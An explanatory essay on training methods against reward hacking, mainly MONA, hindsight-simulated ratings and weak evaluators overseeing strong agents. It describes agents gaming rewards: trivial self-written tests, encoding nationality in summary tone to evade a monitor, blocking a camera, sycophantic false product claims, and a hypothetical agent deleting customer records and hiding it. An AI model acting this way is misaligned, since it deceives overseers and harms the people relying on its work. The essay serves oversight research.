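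The first was the programming task in which the agent writes the tests for its own code. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A frozen copy of the same model rated the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

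After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a problem about sorting a list of numbers by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs of each kind, MONA agents had lower measured rewards than ordinary agents but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

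MONA's agents avoided trivial tests, but the reason is unclear. Filan pointed out to Lindner that a rater that checks only correctness should give full marks to ten copies of an easy, correct test. Lindner replied that the model did not start with a habit of writing trivial tests, and that MONA gave it no incentive to develop one. He also thought the rater probably scored varied tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

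The result may therefore depend on a mild bias in the evaluator. Human reviewers probably have a similar bias, since ten identical tests look odd even to someone who couldn't say what is wrong with them. But when an evaluator rates the first step of a hack as highly as the honest alternative, MONA gives no protection, and the agent's choice depends on its earlier habits.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

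In the second setting, the agent reviewed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It wrote a summary of each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. A frozen model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary, including indirect ones. The final reward was +1 if the decision matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would earn a higher reward. They labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. An agent that looks only at income and expenses is right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that knows the nationality can get the full reward of 1.

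The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To see how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' rewards fell sharply, so nationality must have been influencing their decisions. The signal seems to have been the tone of the summary. For an applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the requested loan as relatively small when the applicant was Welsh. When the nationality was changed to English, it added that the loan was still significant because so little income was left over.

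MONA's agents scored about 0.4, the most they could get without using nationality. Changing the nationality made no difference to their rewards. Each method had five training runs.

In one run of this experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality and instead hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The final reward was thus enough to produce the hidden signal, and the monitor had little influence with either version of its reward. This complicates the explanation that the agent learned to evade the monitor.

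The hack also came to rely more on the two steps working together as training went on. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted summaries were enough by themselves. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to read the signal in its own summaries.

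MONA's agents had an easier task than most real agents would. Nothing in the first step rewarded them for including useful information, yet their summaries contained enough for good decisions. Lindner thinks this happened because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agents could repeat almost everything. If applications were long and summaries had to be short, the evaluator would also have to judge which facts the second step would need.

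### Blocking the camera

The third setting was a simulated four-by-four grid containing two boxes, with a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with at most 50 moves per attempt. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

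To set the approvals, the researchers first computed a policy that does the task as intended, then scored each move by how well that policy would do if it took over afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because the intended policy would still push in only one box. With these exact approvals, MONA's agent pushed in one box, while an agent that took all later rewards into account blocked the camera.

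An agent trained with MONA might avoid the hack only because it never happens to try it. To test this, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a new network needed. MONA therefore changed which behaviour training reinforced, rather than only keeping the agent from trying the hack.

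This setting also let the researchers vary the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when training adjusts an action. Without discounting, a horizon of *h* steps replaces MONA's objective with

E[r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_{i+h−1} + A_{i+h−1}]

Setting *h* = 1 gives MONA, and extending *h* to the end of the task gives ordinary training. The gridworld experiment used a close variant that adds the approval at every step. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this hack quickly increased its reward and eventually from nearly all starting positions.

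### Noisy approvals and longer horizons

Real evaluators make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approvals. With a lot of noise and a horizon of one step, the agent often failed at the task. A longer horizon helped because the agent could learn partly from the rewards. When the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera.

The agent did the task properly at a range of horizons between these extremes. Noise in the approvals did less damage than Lindner had expected. It raised the lower end of the range but hardly changed the upper end, which depends on how many moves separate the start of the hack from its reward. As an illustration, he gave a range of roughly five to 15 steps for noisy approvals.

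The researchers also made the hack harder by using four partly transparent boxes, so the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. A developer who knew how many steps a hack required could use this to choose a horizon, but with that knowledge it would usually be simpler to prevent the hack directly.

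Random noise is also a fairly harmless kind of error, because it is unlikely to favour all the moves that lead to a hack, whereas a consistent bias might. For example, a model that always gives high scores to cleaning up temporary tables would favour the deletion script every time. Lindner expects that realistic biases mostly would not reward the first steps of a hack, but he considers the question open.

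A longer horizon does not always improve the agent's results, either. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path again. The same effect can make a short horizon unsafe, because the first move of a long hack may happen to look good in the short run. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They argue that an agent is much less likely to reach a hack by accident than through training that searches for it.

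### Only two steps

The programming and loan tasks each had only two steps. They show that MONA can stop a language model from preparing a hack one step ahead, but they are weak evidence that it would work over a trajectory of 5,760 actions. The gridworld allowed longer sequences, but it had just 16 squares for the agent to move on, and the approvals were computed from a policy that already did the task correctly.

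Lindner told Filan that the team began with more complex and realistic tasks but could not get ordinary reinforcement learning to work on language models over many steps. He expected this to be much easier by the time of the interview in mid-2025.

In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try this, and in some cases an agent that could afford a high price signalled this by opening with a bid of 0.0001. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did. Ordinary training produced no lasting hack, so the researchers could not test whether MONA would prevent one.

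### Replacing exact approvals with a learned evaluator

The gridworld's exact approvals are unrealistic, since a developer who already had a policy that did the task properly could use that policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced these approvals with scores from a trained evaluator made of two simple statistical models. Both models took the time, the state and the move as inputs. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it was hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

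| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, exact approvals | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, best learned evaluator | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is Heath's own result, in which the agent never hacked but mostly failed to do the task.

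Heath's results are weak evidence about whether learned evaluators work with MONA. None of the runs lasted more than 3,072 training steps, about 0.3% of the original training. If every attempt runs to the limit of 50 moves, 1,536 steps is only about 31 attempts. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath also ran most settings only once, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

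Runs of 1,536 steps with ordinary training and with exact approvals would help to separate the possible explanations. If ordinary training also produced no hacking, the absence of hacking could not be attributed to the evaluator. If exact approvals also produced little intended behaviour, the evaluator's errors would explain little of why the rate was only 11.9%.

Heath's evaluator also requires somebody to recognise the hack first, because one of its two models learns from examples of hacking. MONA was meant to make this unnecessary, and the original approvals contained no information about blocking the camera. An evaluator that learned only what good work looks like would be a closer test of the idea.

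### Good strategies that the evaluator cannot foresee

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a strategy whose value the evaluator can't see in advance, even if the strategy is excellent. MONA should normally earn less measured reward than well-optimised ordinary training, because it does not maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

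Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks move 37 is a poor example. Lee Sedol did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but soon began to understand it. Other moves by Go programs have puzzled people for longer, but in Filan's experience, looking about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200 is often enough to make sense of them. An evaluator that thinks for a while may therefore approve many moves it would never have thought of.

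Lindner makes the same point about research. He finds it much easier to recognise a good proposal than to write one, so an agent trained on his approvals could become a better researcher than he is. Filan suggested testing this directly by training a Go program on approvals from another program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the trained program surpasses its evaluator. Go would suit this test because the winner of a game is clear. Research proposals would be harder to test this way, because a proposal that impresses an expert may still produce no useful results.

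Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has a severe drawback. The supervisor has to know why each action is useful before its effects appear, whereas in ordinary training the supervisor only has to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. For the migration, the company would need an evaluator that understands database work well enough to judge thousands of commands in advance. With an outcome reward, the company could just check the new database.

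That comparison favours ordinary training when the check is reliable. If the agent can pass the check by deleting customers, some of the performance MONA gives up has no value. In the programming experiment, MONA's agents earned less measured reward but wrote better code. MONA therefore gives up the most useful performance where results are easy to measure correctly, as in Go, and the least where a high score is weak evidence of good work.

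Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to find and correct most reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first, but would use MONA for a safety property so important that even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. Some training is already myopic in their sense because, according to Lindner, developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically optimise one response at a time.

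### How much to put in one step

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so designers can make steps longer or shorter, and their choice determines which hacks MONA covers. Suppose the agent writes one long script that moves the 3,000 records to a temporary table, deletes the table and compares the counts. If the whole script is one step, the loss of the records is a single-step hack that only the evaluator can prevent. If each command is a separate step, the hack takes several steps, and MONA removes the incentive to set it up.

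Single-step hacks also occurred in the programming experiment. Some agents wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this kind of hack. The penalty for long code discouraged it, because a program that lists every case is longer than one that solves the problem. The researchers could add the penalty because they had noticed the hack, so this kind of fix becomes unreliable when hacks are hard to notice.

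Short steps also have drawbacks. Lindner suggests having an agent work for an hour, rather than a day, before someone judges whether its approach is good. For the migration, hour-long steps would require 48 approvals, each covering 120 actions, while approving each command separately would require 5,760. The evaluator may also find an hour of work easier to judge than one command without its context. Hour-long steps give the agent more freedom to find good methods, but also to hide something.

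Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up an irreversible plan. To apply it, a developer needs to know what the agent can do in that time and how reliably the evaluator judges work of that length. Better evaluators would allow longer steps, while more capable agents would require shorter ones. Farquhar and colleagues concede that, for very capable agents, a short enough step may be severely restrictive and that nobody knows how short it would have to be.

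### Ngo's objection

Ngo's second argument, about safety, is that an agent trained one step at a time may still learn to think far ahead. If the evaluator rewards actions for their long-term usefulness, the agent can earn high approval by working out the long-term consequences itself, and could develop long-term goals in the process.

Myopic training is also less distinctive mathematically than it seems. Take any approval function A(s, a), which scores action *a* in state *s*, and define the reward for a step that leads to state *s′* as

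R = A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole task prefers the same actions as one that maximises A at each step, because the later terms cancel on average. Every myopic objective thus has an ordinary counterpart with the same best behaviour, and short-sighted training cannot be safe merely because it is short-sighted.

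Despite the equivalence, the two methods may still differ in risk in practice, because nobody would write down R without first having the approvals. A company that uses ordinary training is more likely to choose a simple reward, such as one point for matching record counts, and a small fault in that reward can make a long, destructive plan score highest. Approvals would have to be wrong at several steps, in ways that fit together, to favour the same plan.

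They could be compatible if the evaluator were misled about the future. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The evaluator reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the AI is building up to propaganda, the evaluator may imagine the propaganda, find it persuasive or expect it to sell well, and approve the first paragraph for that reason.

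Lindner accepts that a policy of this kind could earn the highest approval, but he replies that training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through small changes, each of which must raise approval at some step. The first moves of a long manipulation usually look strange or pointless, so they would normally get less approval than honest work. This argument is plausible for a model that starts without such plans, but less reassuring for one that already has long-term goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a model might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. MONA removes only one source of the incentive to plan a hack, so developers would still need other grounds for trusting the agent.

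Filan worked out that an evaluator's forecast causes trouble when the evaluator correctly predicts that setting 3,000 records aside will make the counts match, but doesn't foresee that the agent will do this by deleting them. An evaluator that doesn't predict the match gives the action no extra approval, and one that also foresees the deletion disapproves. Lindner thinks that evaluators will rarely predict a result without foreseeing how the agent will get it, but he has no general method for designing approvals that avoid this problem.

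## Predicted, simulated and observed outcomes as the basis for a score

Under MONA, the evaluator scores an action before anyone knows its outcome. The company could learn more by first trying the action on a copy of the database, or by waiting for the bills. But once a score depends on the outcome, the agent can raise it by influencing the outcome, including in ways the company would not want. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct an approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The six differ mainly in how much the approval depends on the results the agent achieves.

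### Six ways to construct an approval

In the earlier example, the agent chooses at step 1,000 between repairing 3,000 faulty customer records and setting them aside in a temporary table. The company measures success by whether the record counts match at the end. They match 70% of the time if the agent repairs the records, and always if it sets them aside and then deletes them. Suppose also that they match 60% of the time if the agent sets the records aside and comes back later to repair them, because it has less time left. The approvals below are invented to show how each construction could score the two actions.

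| Basis of the approval | Repair | Set aside | Training favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The evaluator predicts how it would finish the job itself | 0.70 | 0.60 | Repairing |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | 0.70 | 0.65 | Repairing |
| A more powerful predictor makes the forecast | 0.70 | 0.95 | Setting aside |
| The evaluator finishes the job in a simulation | 0.70 | 0.80 | Setting aside |
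| The agent finishes the job in a simulation | 0.70 | 1.00 | Setting aside |
| The agent finishes the real job | 0.70 | 1.00 | Setting aside |

When the evaluator predicts the outcome of finishing the job itself, it uses only the current state and its knowledge of how it would proceed. It therefore approves a hack only if it would carry out the hack too. However, the agent gets no credit for starting anything the evaluator could not complete. For example, an evaluator that can't write a script to rebuild the indexes would give little credit for preparing for one.

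Predicting how useful the action will be to the agent recovers some of this performance, because recognising a good plan is easier than carrying one out. The evaluator still doesn't see what the agent does next. In the table, the evaluator assumes that the agent would handle the leftover records slightly better than the evaluator would. Farquhar and colleagues expect this construction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. It can fail if the evaluator expects the counts to match but doesn't foresee the deletion.

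The company could also pay for a better forecast, from a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on a result and the price serves as a probability. The agent could then learn plans that only specialists understand. But traders earn money by predicting the result correctly, even if a hack produces it. If they have noticed that migrations with a temporary table nearly always end in matching counts, the price will rise, and the company will reward the first step of a hack that nobody has explained to it. The company would do better to have traders bet on whether an audit will find every customer.

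A simulation adds real test results, such as a script that crashes on an unusual name. But if the evaluator finishes the job in the simulation, a hack can return because the evaluator may complete the hack by accident. Suppose the agent calls its temporary table "duplicates to remove", and the evaluator deletes the table in half of the simulated runs. Approval is 1 in those runs and 0.60 in the others, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. Setting the records aside would be the better-scoring action even if the label misled the evaluator in only slightly more than a quarter of the runs.

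If the agent finishes the job in the simulation, it can delete the records itself, and its incentives are close to those of ordinary training. The remaining protection comes from what the simulation leaves out. For example, if the simulation contains no staff, the agent cannot learn to reassure a worried engineer by email. The agent should perform nearly as well as it would with ordinary training in the same simulation, but ordinary training would be simpler to run. Letting the agent finish the real job removes the remaining protection and recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

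The order of the list is mostly conjecture. Heath tested several kinds of learned approval but left both kinds of simulation for future work. Farquhar and colleagues did run one experiment in which a second model finished the task.

### A frozen model makes the loan decision

In the main MONA runs of the loan task, where the data rewards discrimination by nationality, a model scored each summary by whether it referred to nationality. For the extra experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model read the summary and make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time.

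The agent quickly returned to the hack by learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the loan decisions changed.

Freezing the second model stops it from learning a private code with the agent, but the model still responds to what it reads. Even an untrained model is more likely to reject an applicant whose finances sound worrying. During training, the agent produces many summaries, and those that happen to push the frozen model towards the rewarded decision get higher approval. Because the frozen model does not change, the agent can learn which wording influences it. The tone affects the decision and the reward within the score for one step, so short-sighted training does not prevent this.

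In the gridworld with the camera, the approvals also assumed that a fixed policy would take over after each move, yet the agent did not learn to hack. That policy pushed in one box whatever the agent had done, so the agent could not lead it into pushing in two. The important question is therefore whether the agent can lead the model that finishes the task into completing the hack. Even a trusted model with entirely good intentions could do so, for example by deleting a table with a misleading name.

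The summaries from the main MONA runs seem to have contained no such steering. When a frozen model made decisions from them, it earned only about half the reward that the agent earned by making its own decisions.

### Ratings after a simulated purchase

Forecasts have their own weakness, because an agent can mislead whoever makes them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers. In their main setting, a shopper chooses among three products or buys nothing. The shopper may, for example, need an 8K television but has to ask the chatbot about each product's features.

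In ordinary training on feedback, a rater scores the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rater gives a score only after a shopper has decided what to buy and a model has simulated the consequences. The rater might learn, for example, that a television does not have 8K resolution after all. During training, Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, simulated both the human rater and the consequences. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting.

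They measured the true value of the advice separately. Buying nothing counts as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. For a suitable product, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. The table gives the results for a small chatbot, Llama 2 7B, after reinforcement learning, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| When the rater scored the chatbot | Rating | True value |
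|---|---:|---:|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please shoppers by claiming features that the products lacked. Hindsight ratings largely prevented this, even with the small model as the simulator.

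Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small chatbot on 200 people, who acted as buyers. Right after the conversation, they rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.69. After they learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The true value of the advice was −0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. Real people thus gave nearly the same immediate ratings to a chatbot that misled them and one that mostly helped.

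A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, provided that it never sees the conversation, because its mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot said and the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them. The simulator must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight covering N steps after the first can miss at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value between two policies, where γ is the discount. If the company discounts results by 10% a day, three weeks of hindsight misses at most 10%. At 1% a day, it could miss up to 80%. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for long processes with many stages, which would include most database migrations.

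### When hindsight helps

Farquhar and colleagues point out that RLHS addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack in which a chatbot gets a high score from one misleading answer. The evaluator can see in hindsight that the answer was false. MONA is meant for multi-step hacks, which can produce a result that looks good even in hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep the evaluator's foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks.

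In both experiments, however, the agent writes a text, another model reads it and makes a decision, and the result of that decision affects the agent's score. The experiments differ in what counts as a good result. The chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so it can do well only by helping the shopper choose. In the loan task, a good result means agreement with labels that favour Welsh applicants, so the agent can do well by helping the second model discriminate. Hindsight corrects an evaluator's wrong predictions, but it makes matters worse if the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

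An evaluator shown the final record counts for the migration would therefore reward the deletion. Simulating next month's bills from a backup of the old database and comparing them with the bills from the new one would reveal the deletion, because 3,000 customers would get no bill from the new database.

Hindsight is also less reliable when the agent can change what the rater wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate this at −100 beforehand and +100 once converted. If the system is scored by asking Bob afterwards, converting him is the best policy even for a system that looks only one step ahead. A shopper's opinion of a television that lacks 8K resolution is harder to change in this way.

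### How repeated forecasts can recreate long-horizon training

An evaluator that only forecasts can still bring back the incentives of ordinary training if it keeps learning from results. Carroll and colleagues show this for recommender systems, such as the one YouTube used in 2016 to choose videos by how long people would keep watching in that session. Such a system has a predictor Q(s, a), which estimates the long-term result of recommending item *a* to a user in situation *s*. It always recommends the item with the highest estimate:

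π(s) = argmax over *a* of Q(s, a)

Each choice is short-sighted because the system compares single recommendations and doesn't plan a sequence. The company then records what users did and retrains the predictor on the new data. The new predictor estimates the results of the current policy, and choosing the items with the highest estimates improves on that policy. Repeating these two steps, estimation and improvement, is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. With accurate estimates, it converges to the policy with the best long-term result.

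The migration shows how this loop can spread a hack from a later action to an earlier one. At first, agents that set records aside return to them later, so the predictor scores setting records aside at 0.60 and repairing them at 0.70. A few agents happen to delete the temporary table at the end, and the predictor learns that deletion makes the counts match every time. The next agents repair the records at step 1,000 but delete any that have been set aside. After the company retrains the predictor on these agents' trajectories, the predictor scores setting records aside at 1.00. The agents after that learn the two-step hack of setting the records aside and then deleting them, even though training only compared single actions.

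The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate, even for actions that the current agents rarely take, and that the environment stays the same between rounds. Carroll and colleagues warn that neither assumption is likely to hold fully in practice. Real recommender systems also filter and reorder their choices, and it is unknown how much these differences from the proof weaken the effect. In a two-day job with thousands of steps, a hack might take many rounds to spread from the last step to the first.

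MONA guarantees that the agent does at least as well as a fixed expert, which is what one round of policy iteration provides. If the developer uses the trained agent as the next expert, repeating this amounts to ordinary training. A developer who wants MONA's protection must therefore control what the evaluator learns from as well as how many steps the training algorithm looks ahead, because an evaluator trained on the outcomes of past trajectories may have learned from past hacks.

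### Judging the work or the result

These methods involve an older dispute about whether to judge an agent's conversion script by reading it, perhaps with the agent's explanation (process-based feedback), or by running it and seeing what happens (outcome-based feedback).

Running a script finds mistakes that reviewers miss when they only read it, and this matters more as agents become better than their reviewers. Judging work by its outcome can also replace expertise. A company that knows nothing about databases could promise a reward for database work, wait a year, have accountants look for anything suspicious, and pay only if they find nothing.

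The main argument against scoring by outcomes is that it rewards anything that makes results look good. A coding agent can write software that hides errors, alters logs or invents satisfied users. In Heath's example from automated science, an agent rewarded for statistically significant results can learn to stop collecting data at a convenient moment or to change its hypothesis afterwards. If the agent is instead rewarded only for keeping to a preregistered plan, it may never discover anything.

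Revising rewards later looks like a good compromise. The company could give the migration a provisional reward of 0.8 the same evening and change it to 0 when the bills omit 3,000 customers. Training doesn't have to wait for the bills, and it eventually uses better information. Developers have a commercial reason to revise rewards for every task, not only after misconduct, because it teaches agents to plan for later results.

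However, the revised reward penalises only what somebody eventually discovers. An agent could learn from it never to delete customers, or to avoid deleting them only when someone will find out. Both rules fit all the corrected examples. Suppose that of 100 candidate agents, 90 delete awkward records whenever the same-day check would miss it, five never do, and five do so only when nobody will ever notice. The company can identify the 90 from the bills. If it discards them, the share of agents that delete only when nobody will ever notice rises from 5% to 50%. Training adjusts one network instead of choosing among 100, but the corrections favour the same two kinds of behaviour. They also give the agent an incentive to take account of what happens weeks after it finishes.

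One objection is that permanent concealment is very hard. Customers who get no bill may eventually ask why, and the company has good reason to investigate properly because it is losing money. This is fairly convincing for the migration. It is less convincing when a company can easily train away each visible failure without learning its cause. It fails for harm too severe to correct afterwards, since an agent could do that harm in the first month of a year-long wait.

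The company could instead keep late results out of training and use them only to measure how accurate the evaluator's forecasts were. This removes most of the pressure on the agent to conceal things. A little of that pressure returns if the company replaces evaluators that forecast badly, because the new evaluator will favour whatever led to good results before.

### How well models forecast results

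All the forecast-based approvals depend on how well the evaluator forecasts, but for training, the evaluator mainly needs to rank the available actions correctly. An evaluator that estimates two actions' chances of success at 0.8 and 0.6 when the true chances are 0.5 and 0.3 is badly overconfident, but MONA would still train the agent to take the better action.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests this kind of ranking. A model reads a research goal and two ideas, and predicts which idea will score higher on a benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 20.1% of the time before training on such pairs and 77.1% afterwards, better than much larger frontier models. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 20.1% may partly reflect answers in an unusable form. If an evaluator ranked pairs of actions in the migration with 77.1%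 accuracy, it would rank the worse action higher about 1,300 times in 5,760 steps. Many of these errors would do little harm, because most single decisions in a long job make little difference.

The improvement came from training on known results, but such training could also teach an evaluator to favour past hacks. Benchmark scores are a fairly safe source of these results if the experiments were run honestly, while records of an agent's own earlier work are riskier.

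*TasteVal* (2026) asks models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. A researcher who can predict a result can skip that experiment and spend the computing budget on experiments whose results are uncertain. The researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that chance alone keeps the prediction error from falling below 0.211 on their scale.

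Some developers already use such forecasts to train agents. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a method in which a language model predicts the result of running a research agent's code, and the prediction serves as the agent's reward. This avoids running every experiment, but the agent can be rewarded for code that only looks as if it will work.

Forecasts of public events are a harder test, because the models' forecasts are compared with those of people who have money at stake. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 matches before they were played. None had a better Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the results) than the betting market. Some of these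 models have newer versions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which larger models and special training narrowed the gap to the best human forecasters but did not close it. Those studies are too old to show how current models compare with those forecasters.

The four models in the World Cup test picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) likewise reports that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, which limits the benefit of averaging them. If one evaluator fails to foresee that a temporary table will lead to deleted customers, a second model of the same generation may well miss it too.

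## Helping a weaker trusted model judge a stronger agent

The company with the new database may have good reason to trust only a small, older model that could not have planned the migration itself. This evaluator might find no fault in the agent's work because it can't follow the work. Developers can give a weak evaluator more evidence, get other models to help it, or use its judgements to train a stronger evaluator. Some of these methods rely on untrusted helpers.

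An evaluator doesn't have to be able to do a task to judge it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested models on the household and shopping tasks of ALFWorld and WebShop. When the models did the tasks themselves, they often pursued an easy subgoal before the one that had to come first. As judges, the same models could recognise the value of actions they overlooked when acting, if they saw the whole trajectory and had to decide whether each action had helped achieve the goal. Training on these judgements improved agents even on tasks the judging model rarely completed. However, both sets of tasks are short and simple, and an evaluator that must approve an action before it runs sees only the trajectory so far.

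Early research on helping weak judges used people as the judges. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered exam questions and time-limited questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did much better with the model than either they or the model did alone. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mostly of historical interest.

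### OpenAI's code reviewer

The simplest way to help a weaker model judge a stronger agent is to give it more evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that reviews every change to OpenAI's internal code. Most earlier automated reviewers read only the lines that a change added or removed, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can miss how a change affects the rest of the software. For example, a script that writes dates in a new format may look fine unless the reviewer also reads the billing program, which still expects the old format.

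GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code than when it saw only the code change. Further training for code review improved the results again.

OpenAI wants the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is worth an engineer's time:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

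Suppose a bug would take up ten hours of work, checking a comment takes a quarter of an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment with a 20% chance of being correct then saves 2 − 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.95 hours on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 hours. In training, OpenAI prefers an oversensitive check that catches as many mistakes as possible, so it treats the deployed reviewer and the training reward as separate problems, even though both involve finding faults in code.

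By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The comments therefore seem useful, but these figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. Engineers may also misjudge a comment. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

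The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so the reviewer is not a weaker trusted model. It could share the agent's mistakes, or the agent could learn to write code that gets past it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer stayed about as effective on Codex's code as on people's, but they couldn't directly measure evasion. When they reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on Codex's code than on human code.

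Tools can also make a weak evaluator worse. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. People carried out pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers then swapped the instructions to create failures that look like competent work. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon.

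The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, for the 528 harder cases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Whole record in one request | With tools to inspect the record |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Qwen 3.6 27B is a small open model, and its weakness makes it more likely to qualify as trusted. Without tools, it accepted 93.8% of the successful recordings but rejected only 61.5% of the failures. With tools, it rejected slightly more failures but also wrongly rejected many more successes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the models used different software to inspect the records. Still, a company should test its own evaluator with and without tools before assuming that tools will help.

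### Splitting the judgement into parts

A model that can't judge a whole database migration may still be able to judge one of its scripts. Decomposition replaces a difficult question, such as whether the new database is correct, with easier ones about each table and each conversion. The evaluator, or another model, then combines the answers.

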